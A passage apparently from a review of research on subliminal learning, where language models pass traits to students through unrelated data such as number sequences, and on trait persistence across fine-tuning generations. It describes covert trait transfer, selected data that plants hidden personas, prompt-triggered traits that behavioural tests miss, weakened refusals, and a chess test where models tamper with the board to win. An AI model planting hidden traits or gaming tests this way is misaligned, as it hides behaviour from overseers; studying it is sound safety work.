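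Liu and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts how far training moves the student towards the trait. For single examples and single steps, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.27. For ten groups of examples sorted by gap, with 200 training steps on each, they were between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of this increase occurs because averaging over groups removes much of the noise between examples. The increase is still consistent with the digit experiment, where individually weak effects also added up.

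### What the student learns from the numbers

An early explanation was that some tokens are linked inside the model. Zur, Loftus and colleagues found in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of apparently unrelated tokens such as "087". A teacher that loves owls would then write 087 more often, and a student that learned to write 087 would become fonder of owls. Schrodi and colleagues later removed the linked tokens from the data and still found subliminal learning. They traced the signal to a small number of divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourites would most likely write different numbers. When they excluded these positions from training, the effect disappeared.

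*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* gives some support to both ideas. It studies a teacher's preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias passed to the student in seven of eight models, by under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens reduced the shift to a quarter of its original size, within the range of noise, and the links between tokens predicted which letters passed most strongly.

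Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but they leave open what changes inside the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that it learns a steering vector, a trait direction like the one that Lu and colleagues added to their models. They computed two vectors:

*v*_teacher = mean activations with the trait prompt − mean activations with a neutral prompt

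*v*_student = mean activations after fine-tuning − mean activations before, both with a neutral prompt

During training, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's, while in students trained on ordinary numbers the alignment stayed near 0.1. When the researchers added *v*_teacher to the activations of a teacher with no trait prompt, its numbers still passed on the trait. When they removed *v*_teacher from a prompted teacher, its numbers passed on almost nothing. Adding *v*_student to the original model produced the preference without any training, and undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the effect. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector is not the whole explanation.

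This account does explain why some animal preferences fail to pass from teacher to student. Across 16 animals, the strength of the preference that steering could produce predicted how well it passed to the student through numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. Steering could not produce a preference for four of the animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and none of those preferences passed. Students did learn random steering vectors, in that their activations moved in the same direction as the teacher's, but a random vector has no recognisable effect on behaviour.

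It also gives a reason why the teacher and student need to share a base model. A vector for loving cats has recognisable effects, such as more talk of cats, and accidental ones, such as changes in the choice of digits. The filter removes the recognisable effects but leaves the accidental ones, which depend on how a particular model arranges its concepts. When Blank and colleagues steered the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the corresponding prompts.

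**The low-rank dispute.** In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that the effect is an artifact of training the student with a low-rank adapter (LoRA). As they increased the adapter's rank, the effect rose and then fell. The preference for cats passed best at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank, and no preference passed when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also got no effect from full fine-tuning on three models. They also found that plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as Adam, the usual optimiser, but did not pass on the trait, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated its updates.

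The title's claim is too strong. Low-rank training makes subliminal learning much easier to produce in a language model, but it isn't necessary. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples per dataset and the same learning rate for every rank. When the learning rate is chosen separately for each rank, very low ranks also pass on the trait, and the highest ranks do too with hundreds of thousands of examples. Full fine-tuning comes close to the highest ranks with about a million examples. New examples help more than repeated passes over the same ones. At high ranks, two passes over 25,800 examples have more effect than 40 passes over 10,000, as one would expect if the student needs many different divergence tokens to single out the right trait. Subliminal learning also occurs in the digit networks, which have no adapters.

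**Skills.** Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) put the steering account to a harder test in *Beyond Owls* by looking for subliminal transfer of things that no simple prompt can produce. They trained a teacher to imitate a small neural network with random weights, which turns four numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this function. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and its answers to everyday instructions, after removing anything with digits or words from the task. The student's answers explained 38 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for the best linear formula. The original model could hardly produce an answer in the right format.

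A steering vector that the researchers optimised directly for this task matched the student on inputs like those in training, at 39 per cent. On inputs outside the training range, the vector explained 11 per cent and the student explained 29. The result was similar for counting letters, where training on unrelated answers from a teacher that counted well raised a student's accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, and the best vector reached 48.8. A single vector may account for much of a preference for cats, but these students learned something that one vector, added at one layer, could not reproduce.

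The random-network result depended on training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained only on the tokens the teacher chose learned the answer format perfectly but nothing measurable about the function. Letter counting did pass through chosen tokens alone, perhaps because the original model could already count letters, though badly, while the random function was entirely new to it.

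### Transfer between different architectures

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, report hidden effects that do cross between model families, which seems to contradict the owl experiment. Their explanation begins with an approximation. For a system prompt *s*, a question *p* and a response *r*, a model's log-probability is close to an inner product of two vectors:

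log *P*(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ ⟨φ(*s*), ψ(*p*, *r*)⟩

The vector φ(*s*) represents the effect of the system prompt, and ψ(*p*, *r*) represents the question together with its response. Both vectors have about 10,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible texts. An instruction such as "always reply in Spanish" corresponds to a direction, φ(*s*) − φ(∅), where ∅ is an empty prompt. Almost any training example, even one about something else, points slightly along that direction or slightly against it. Training a model on thousands of examples selected because they point slightly along it can move the model a long way in that direction.

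The selection method uses preference data, in which each question has a better response *r*⁺ and a worse one *r*⁻. One model scores every pair by how much the system prompt increases its own preference for the better response:

Score = [log *P*(*r*⁺ | *s*, *p*) − log *P*(*r*⁻ | *s*, *p*)] − [log *P*(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log *P*(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores, remove any that are directly related to the target trait, and train a second model on the rest. Some models trained this way replied in Spanish, although the selected data contained no Spanish. Others favoured a chosen animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that data selected this way strengthen the target trait more than a random subset of the same size does.

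In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes from a class taught by one of the method's inventors, Syla and Li (2026) predict that the method should also work on a model from another family. They further assume that ψ is roughly the same in different models, so an example that points towards Spanish in one model also does so in others. Taken literally, this assumption predicts too much, because it implies that numbers from an owl-loving GPT model should also work on Qwen.

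The two results probably differ because of the data. Preference data consist of ordinary questions and answers, which language models understand in broadly similar ways, whereas the link between certain digits and owls is an accident of one model's weights. The experiment with Stalin and New York City fits this explanation, because it also used ordinary prose and its traits passed between model families. So does a test by Liu and colleagues, in which the student used its own preference gap to choose which of another model's number sequences to learn from. Transfer was still much weaker than between copies of the same model.

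Using one model to select another's training data also complicates the study of descent. The scoring model wrote none of the text and contributed no weights, so the trained model is not its descendant in the usual sense. But the trained model still acquires a trait that the scoring model was used to pick out. Two unrelated models trained on the same selected dataset could share an odd trait that looks inherited.

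### How much of the trait passes

Most of these experiments ask whether a trait passes at all. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured what share of it does. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by steering it away from its refusal direction, at several strengths. The teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless questions, and a student with the same base learned from the answers. The transfer ratio is

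τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (steered teacher's rate − unsteered teacher's rate)

where each rate is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. A ratio of 0 means that nothing passed, and 1 means that the student changed as much as the teacher did.

| Steering strength | None | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
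| Llama-2 student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio τ | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio τ | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The Qwen student's failures rose steadily with its teacher's, while the Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had almost entirely stopped refusing. At −0.15, the Llama teacher failed almost half the time, but its student was hardly distinguishable from the control.

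The individual ratios are imprecise because there were only 100 test requests. At the strongest steering, the 95 per cent interval for the Qwen student's failure rate runs from 50 to 69 per cent. The transfer may also not have been entirely subliminal, because the answers were ordinary prose, and a teacher steered away from refusing may write with fewer warnings or a more compliant tone even when the question is harmless. König and colleagues did not test a teacher steered in random directions, which would have shown whether any disturbance of the teacher makes its students less safe.

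The same calculation works for two of the skills and habits in *Beyond Owls* if the untrained model is the baseline for both teacher and student. The best letter-counting student gained 32.5 percentage points and its teacher gained 67.9, a ratio of 0.48. The ratio for a tendency to cheat at chess is 0.53. All these figures come from a single round of distillation and may not hold when a student teaches other models.

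van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, give the best picture so far of how uneven the effect is. OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of the GPT-4 models used in the original work, so they repeated the number experiment with three models that anyone can download. Qwen2.5-7B showed a large effect, Gemma 3 4B a smaller one and the French company Mistral's Ministral 8B almost none. The cause of Ministral's resistance is unknown.

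In the most dramatic result, Qwen students of a teacher that had been told to love Donald Trump named him as their favourite in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for students trained on ordinary numbers. Preferences for politicians passed significantly more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did, the opposite of what simple copying would produce. The animal students also became less coherent in general, and only about half of their replies were valid answers to the question, compared with 99 per cent for the controls.

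van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to carry less of the signal, since they leave the teacher fewer choices. The opposite happened, and the effect grew as they went from three digits to two and then to one. Chess moves also worked as a carrier, though less well than numbers. A simple classifier could barely tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

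### Which traits pass, and under which conditions

When the teacher and student have different base models, the traits that pass reliably are those that leave some trace in meaningful text, such as a style, a way of reasoning or a warm attitude to New York. When they share a base model, a much wider range of traits can pass, regardless of what the text is about. A shared base is realistic when a company trains a model on the output of its own earlier version.

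When teacher and student share a base model, simple preferences pass best if the model already represents them strongly enough for steering to bring them out. Conditional traits can also pass, though less completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's name. The rate was nearly as high for women's names that the teacher had never trained on. A test that used no women's names would not have detected the trait.

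The chess experiment shows that students can acquire a teacher's tendency to act in a certain way, as well as its tendency to say certain things. The model plays against a chess engine that it can beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. The untrained model tried to tamper in 10.9 per cent of games. A steered teacher tried in every game, and students trained on its number sequences tried in 58.3 per cent. Students trained on numbers from the unsteered model, or from teachers steered in random directions, tried in at most 7.3 per cent. The refusal study lacks these random controls, which make it much more likely that the students acquired the tendency to tamper than that training simply disrupted their behaviour.

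Small changes to the data can prevent subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within each answer or paraphrasing the text is enough. However, Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning in data that the biased teacher had paraphrased, presumably because the teacher had generated every word of the paraphrases.

How strongly a student shows its teacher's trait can depend on whether it is tested with the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. At the best adapter rank, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the same prompt and in 12.9 per cent when the prompt was empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 per cent. Another student, trained with a prompt that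 introduced it as ChatGPT, named wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt and in fewer than 1 per cent under Qwen's default. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. These students learned something close to a conditional trait triggered by the system prompt, although nobody had designed it that way.

A student can carry a trait that a given test does not reveal. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found this in models that handle both text and images. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with various preferences, then used each student to interpret the prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often than before, but did not do the same for a favourite colour or artistic style. The researchers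 could still identify the teacher's preference from the student's weights in nearly every case, including preferences that never appeared in the pictures.

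## What survives a chain of ten models

In most distillation experiments, the student never teaches another model. Real lineages can be longer, and a trait that passes once might fade, settle at some level or grow in later models.

Research on longer chains began with concern about text quality. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which generative models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose the rarer kinds of text. Later work found that keeping enough human-written text in the training data can prevent or reduce this. Not every property declines steadily. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran chains of ten generations, starting each model from the same base. Their measure of how consistently similar meanings get similar sentence structures rose to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the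 tenth, so an experiment that stopped after three generations would have suggested an improvement.

### An owl preference over ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love owls, using 90 short questions and answers for each. Each of these teachers then continued 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers kept only the answers made of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had that student continue number sequences in turn, and repeated the procedure until each teacher's lineage had ten generations of students. Because every student began as a fresh copy and only the teachers' training data mentioned owls, the preference could pass down only through the numbers.

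Vo and colleagues measured the preference in two ways on the same 20 questions, such as which animal a podcast should cover if it has room for one episode. One measure, the keyword count, is the share of answers that contain "owl", "owls" or "owlet". An independent annotator read 340 answers and agreed with the count on all of them.

The activation probe looks for the preference inside the model. The researchers subtracted the base model's average activations from each teacher's, using a separate set of questions. To score a lineage, they added the resulting vectors for the other two teachers and scaled the sum to length 1, which gives a direction *v*. With *h* for the activations, a model's score on a question *q* is then

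*v* · [*h*(model, *q*) − *h*(base, *q*)]

This measures how far the model has moved from the base in the direction that owl training moved the other two teachers. Leaving out the lineage's own teacher keeps its quirks out of the measurement.

The teachers named owls in every answer. Across the three lineages combined, the rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation of students and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The base model did not mention owls once in 300 answers, so the tenth generation still had a clear preference. The probe score fell less, to about 0.575 of the teachers' value in the tenth generation. It stayed close to zero in a control lineage that began with an ordinary copy of the base model.

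### How fast the preference fades

Much of the loss came at the first step, which kept only 55.6 per cent of the previous rate. After that, the rate fell by an average of about 10 per cent per generation. If every step had kept only 55.6 per cent, 0.3 per cent would have been left after ten. The first step differs from the others because its teacher had learned from text about owls, while every later teacher had learned from numbers, as its student would. A transfer ratio from a single round of distillation, such as those König and colleagues measured, may therefore be a poor guide to how much of a trait remains after many rounds.

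The losses also shrank in later generations. Each generation kept an average of 95.5 per cent of its parent's probe score between generations one and five, and 98.5 per cent between five and ten. A power law, with the score at generation *k* proportional to *k*^−0.11, describes the decline closely. Fitted only to the first seven generations, it predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 of the teachers' value for the last three, and the measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. If this pattern continued, doubling the length of the chain would lower the score by about 7 per cent, and generation 100 would have 0.45 of the teachers' value.

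There is a theoretical reason to expect the preference to disappear in the end. In iterated learning, each learner studies examples that the previous learner produced. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, start from a result by Griffiths and Kalish about learners who share the same prior probabilities *P*(*h*) over possible languages *h*. Each learner updates on its data *d* by Bayes' rule,

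*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*)

then picks a language from the updated probabilities and produces a fixed number of sentences for the next learner. Whatever the first language was, the probability of finding language *h* far down the chain tends to *P*(*h*), so the learners' shared prior eventually replaces what the first one learned. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people redraw a picture from memory, each working from the previous person's drawing. The picture began as an owl and after 20 rounds was clearly a cat. Chazelle and Wang prove that a chain can keep its original language indefinitely, with high probability, if each learner gets slightly more examples than the last. The number needs to grow only as the logarithm of the generation.

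In the owl experiment, the base model acts as the prior, so under the theory the owl rate should slowly return to the base model's low rate. However, gradient descent is not Bayesian updating, and a curve that levels off at about 23 per cent fits the owl rates slightly better than one that falls steadily to zero. Ten generations are too few to decide between the two curves.

### Carrying a trait and expressing it

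Vo and colleagues trained all the students with Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. They then repeated the tests with an empty system prompt and with one that introduced the model as ChatGPT.

| System prompt in the test | Teachers naming owls | Tenth generation naming owls | Tenth generation's probe score, relative to the default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
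| Qwen's default | 100% | 21.1% | 100% |
| Empty | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 97% | 1.7% | 67% |

The teachers' 80 per cent shows that the keyword count still works with an empty prompt. The students' preference had become tied to the training prompt, as Nief and colleagues found for a single generation. This had already happened in the first generation, where only 2 of 180 answers mentioned owls when the prompt was empty.

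Even with the empty prompt, the probe score was positive on all 20 questions in every lineage. But a positive score is weak evidence of a preference for owls specifically, because the tenth-generation students also scored positively on a direction the researchers built from two sets of questions about dolphins. And a fourth lineage, in which the preference failed to pass on, kept 15 to 18 per cent of its teacher's probe score under the default prompt.

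Steering provides stronger evidence. For each of the three lineages, the researchers measured the direction from the base model to the tenth-generation student, with the default prompt in place, and added it to the base model's activations. With the successful lineage's direction added and an empty prompt, the base model named owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers, although the students never did so under that prompt. Directions from the control and failed lineages produced no owls. The added vector was nearly as long as the activations it changed, so the experiment shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the students rely on it.

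A model carries a trait if its weights can produce the behaviour in some ordinary setting, and expresses the trait if the behaviour appears in the setting at hand. The tenth-generation students still carry the preference for owls, because the same weights name owls again when the default prompt is restored. With an empty prompt, the internal signal measured by the probe falls to 30 per cent of its usual strength, so the empty prompt seems to weaken the signal itself as well as its expression. An experiment by Nief and colleagues supports this. They copied activations from a student running with the Qwen prompt into the original model running with the ChatGPT prompt, and the original model then showed the student's preference. The ChatGPT prompt therefore does not block the behaviour when the signal is strong enough. But signal strength, at least as the probe measures it, can't fully explain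 the results, because the tenth-generation students kept 67 per cent of their probe score under the ChatGPT prompt and still almost stopped naming owls.

A behavioural rate of zero therefore cannot show that a model lacks a trait. The test may have used the wrong prompt or too few questions. Finding no owls in 20 answers, for example, is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent. Sampling can also hide a trait, because many systems never choose tokens below a probability cut-off. In one run that trained all of a model's weights on 500,000 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, the model almost never named cats during the first thousand steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" rose steadily. Vo and colleagues' tests used the same kind of cut-off.

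Looking inside the model only partly helps a tester who does not know what to look for. Vo and colleagues' probe requires the original teachers. The steering test requires only the student and its base, but the tester still has to guess which behaviour to count. It is also unknown whether a student that names no owls even under the default prompt could still pass on the preference for them.

### Why some lineages fail at the first step

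Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers the same way except for the random seed. All eight named owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. The worst teacher mostly answered the number task with words, which left 444 usable answers out of 30,000, and its lineage was the one that failed.

The small amount of data is enough to explain this failure. When the researchers trained students on 444 answers from a successful teacher, the students named owls 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for a student trained on all of that teacher's usable answers. The source of the data can also matter. A teacher with a larger adapter produced 4,467 usable answers, and a student trained on them named owls once in 60 answers. Students trained on the same number of answers from the successful teacher did so 15 per cent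 of the time. The teachers' perfect scores on the behavioural test did not predict these differences.

The researchers chose two of their three main teachers because so much of their output passed the filter, so the 21.1 per cent figure describes favourable cases rather than a typical lineage. The figure also comes from one harmless preference in one model, trained with small low-rank adapters. Every generation started from the same base model, and switching to an unrelated model partway down the chain would probably end the inheritance.

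### When traits fade, hold or grow

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied chains in which the trait is visible in the training text. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave models one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or misalignment in the form of harmful advice. In the main experiments, each model wrote answers or documents, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on them. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

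Traits mostly faded or held steady, depending largely on the amount of data. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted 20 cycles. With only a few dozen answers, traits usually faded, as expected if small samples give each student an imprecise picture of its teacher.

Traits rarely grew, and the growth was hard to reproduce. It occurred in 12 of the 270 runs with documents. In the runs with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth cycle when the first model had trained on 26. The model in which it grew eventually answered mostly in emojis. When Roe and colleagues repeated runs in which a trait had grown, using the same first model and new random seeds, the trait grew in 43 of 170 attempts. When they also retrained the first model, it grew in 1 of 170, partly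 because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait.

Traits grew much more reliably when each cycle of preference tuning continued from the previous model. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻ is

−log σ(β[log π(*y*⁺)/π_ref(*y*⁺) − log π(*y*⁻)/π_ref(*y*⁻)])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy of it frozen at the start of the cycle, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the loss discourages π from moving away from π_ref. The better answers always came from the latest model and the worse ones from the initial model.

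At the start of a cycle, π equals π_ref, so the bracket is zero and the first update is proportional to

∇log π(*y*⁺) − ∇log π(*y*⁻)

The average of ∇log π is zero over answers sampled from π itself. If training continues from the latest model, the *y*⁺ term therefore averages out, and the remaining term pushes the model away from the initial model's answers. This repeats every cycle, so the changes can add up. If training restarts from the initial model, the *y*⁻ term averages out instead, and the update moves the model towards the latest model's answers from the same starting point in every cycle. In the experiments, continued training raised bliss strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little, while restarting mostly prevented these traits from growing. The models with stronger traits usually remained coherent, though their sentences became shorter.

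The same calculation suggests that supervised training on a model's own answers doesn't push it in a consistent direction. Indeed, Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they kept training one model on its own documents. In *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, an online summary of the work, they acknowledge that restarting is probably an unrealistic safeguard, because developers would lose the improvements from earlier rounds.

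Restarting may also fail to stop a trait that the base already has from growing. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on biographies it had largely written itself. They measured the gap between how it recognised men's and women's occupations. When the model completed biographies from human-written openings, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 with continued training and to 17.9 with restarts. Most of the rise with restarts came in the first round. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which favours likely continuations and may have strengthened existing stereotypes. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap ended at 18.9 with restarts and 13.5 with continued training, but by then the continuously trained model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen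 to chance.

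## Which traits of the parent survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning weakens some of the traits a model inherits from its parent, leaves others unchanged, and often alters some that the developer did not mean to change.

### Biases that follow the base model

Itzhak and colleagues used their crossed experiment to find out where a fine-tuned model's cognitive biases come from. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational choice, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. In the anchoring test, models say how much they would allocate to some purpose, with or without first being asked whether they intend to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The study covered 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each.

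The base models were OLMo-7B, an early Allen Institute model, and Google's T5-11B. The researchers chose them because their published fine-tuned versions had moved in opposite directions on some biases. The score for the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 and fell from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, the score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo.

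The researchers then trained each base model on the other's dataset as well as its own. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's dataset, Flan, contains more than 1,000 language tasks with single answers. On the certainty effect and this measure of belief bias, most OLMo-based models kept negative scores and most T5-based models kept positive ones, whichever dataset they were trained on.

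The researchers compared all 32 biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. Models with different bases were on average 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base, while models trained on different datasets were only 4 per cent further apart than models trained on the same one. The base therefore mattered more than the data, but the groups overlapped heavily. The silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 for models grouped by base and 0.028 for models grouped by data. Seeds also mattered, since some biases almost vanished with one seed and were strong with another.

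OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences caused the biases. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two models much more alike in design, gave the same result. Various developers had fine-tuned them on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

The OLMo and T5 base models barely showed these biases before fine-tuning. OLMo scored 0.00 for bias against sure outcomes, so its descendants did not inherit a visible bias of this kind. They seem to have inherited a disposition to develop one during instruction tuning, which Itzhak and colleagues call a latent bias. Someone who compared only the behaviour of parent and child would conclude that the fine-tuning data created the bias.

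### Why pretrained behaviour might return

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general reason why pretrained behaviour should outlast anything developers add later. It distinguishes resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, from rebound, a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that behaviour when it is trained further.

The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives a text probability *p* can encode it in about −log₂ *p* bits, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the code. Suppose a model of limited size has to compress three datasets together: the pretraining data D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, which teaches the model how to behave, and a still smaller dataset D₃ from some later fine-tuning. The model saves the most bits overall by using its capacity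 on patterns in D₁. Ji and colleagues derive that when D₃ disturbs the model, its fit to each of the other datasets worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here |D| is the amount of data, and Δ is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 billion tokens of alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The equation has the same form as Hooke's law for two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less.

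The derivation assumes that text frequencies follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical weakness. It also treats the three datasets as one mixture, but developers train on them in sequence, and the order could matter a great deal.

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a dataset split into three parts, saved a checkpoint after each part, and had each checkpoint answer a set of new prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers, and earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers. Training loss was lower in the first case in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models, though sometimes by only 0.0002. This is weak evidence for a pull towards the pretrained state, because the two cases use different target texts and the earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable answers. The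 later checkpoints had also already trained on the data that produced the earlier ones.

To test rebound, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models first trained on more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but lost them faster and ended with worse ones. After the first sharp drop, the decline slowed. The drop was also steeper in larger models and in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model, with more pretraining.

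The TinyLlama result agrees with the equation, but the effect of the positive examples does not. Under the equation, a model trained on a larger D₂ should change less when disturbed, yet the models trained on more positive examples changed more. Ji and colleagues compare those models to a spring stretched further from its resting length. This comparison describes the result well, but it does not obviously follow from the amount of data. Larger models may also drop faster because they learn everything faster, including harmful examples.

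### Refusals after harmless tuning

Harmful data teach harmful behaviour directly, so it is hard to tell whether a model trained on them has returned to its base behaviour or learned something new. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by training three models on each of three neutral datasets, designed to teach no particular trait. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers also built a 50-example dataset for each of 24 traits, and training on one took about seven weight updates for the Qwen models.

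Another model scored the answers for each trait from 0 to 100. The researchers converted each score *s* to

log[*q* / (1 − *q*)], where *q* = (*s* + 0.5) / 101

which stretches the two ends of the scale. They averaged the converted scores over the test questions and divided by the standard deviation of the scores for individual answers. A change of 1 in a trait is therefore as large as one standard deviation among individual answers, and it doesn't translate directly into a percentage of requests refused.

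After neutral tuning, Qwen3.5-9B complied slightly more with harmful requests (+0.15) and showed less care for the user (−0.34). Tuning on other traits had larger effects, averaging +0.56 for compliance and −0.99 for care. As Hunter and colleagues recount, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour, though less than a few deliberately harmful examples do. The new runs suggest this still happens in a 2026 model, but that the effect of truly neutral data can be small. A small average change can also include a much larger loss in one language, as happened in the small Gemma model after harmless training in Portuguese.

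Hunter and colleagues define drift as the average change in a trait when they train a model on other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift tended to reverse the changes that Qwen's later training had made to the base model. Across the 24 traits, it had a correlation of 0.88 with the base model's score minus the finished model's score. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both quantities are differences from the same starting score, and a score near one end of the scale can only move away from it. After controlling for the starting score, the correlation was still 0.72. For the neutral datasets, the correlation with the difference between the base and finished models was 0.43.

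This is better evidence for a return to the base model than Ji and colleagues' own experiments, but it comes from a single pair of models. The correlation shows the direction the model moved, but not how much of the way back to the base it went. The experiment also did not vary the amount of pretraining or alignment data, so it cannot test the compression argument.

### Traits that withstand harmful tuning

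In June 2026 OpenAI published evidence that some traits can last much better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, with 5 per cent of the data rewarding fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned both this model and one that had not gone through the reinforcement learning to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice.

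| Test | Score lost without reinforcement learning | Score lost with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at medical answers, which the harmful data targeted. On tests outside medicine, the trait-trained model's scores fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model. The trait training therefore did little to protect the medical answers, but it seems to have limited the damage elsewhere.

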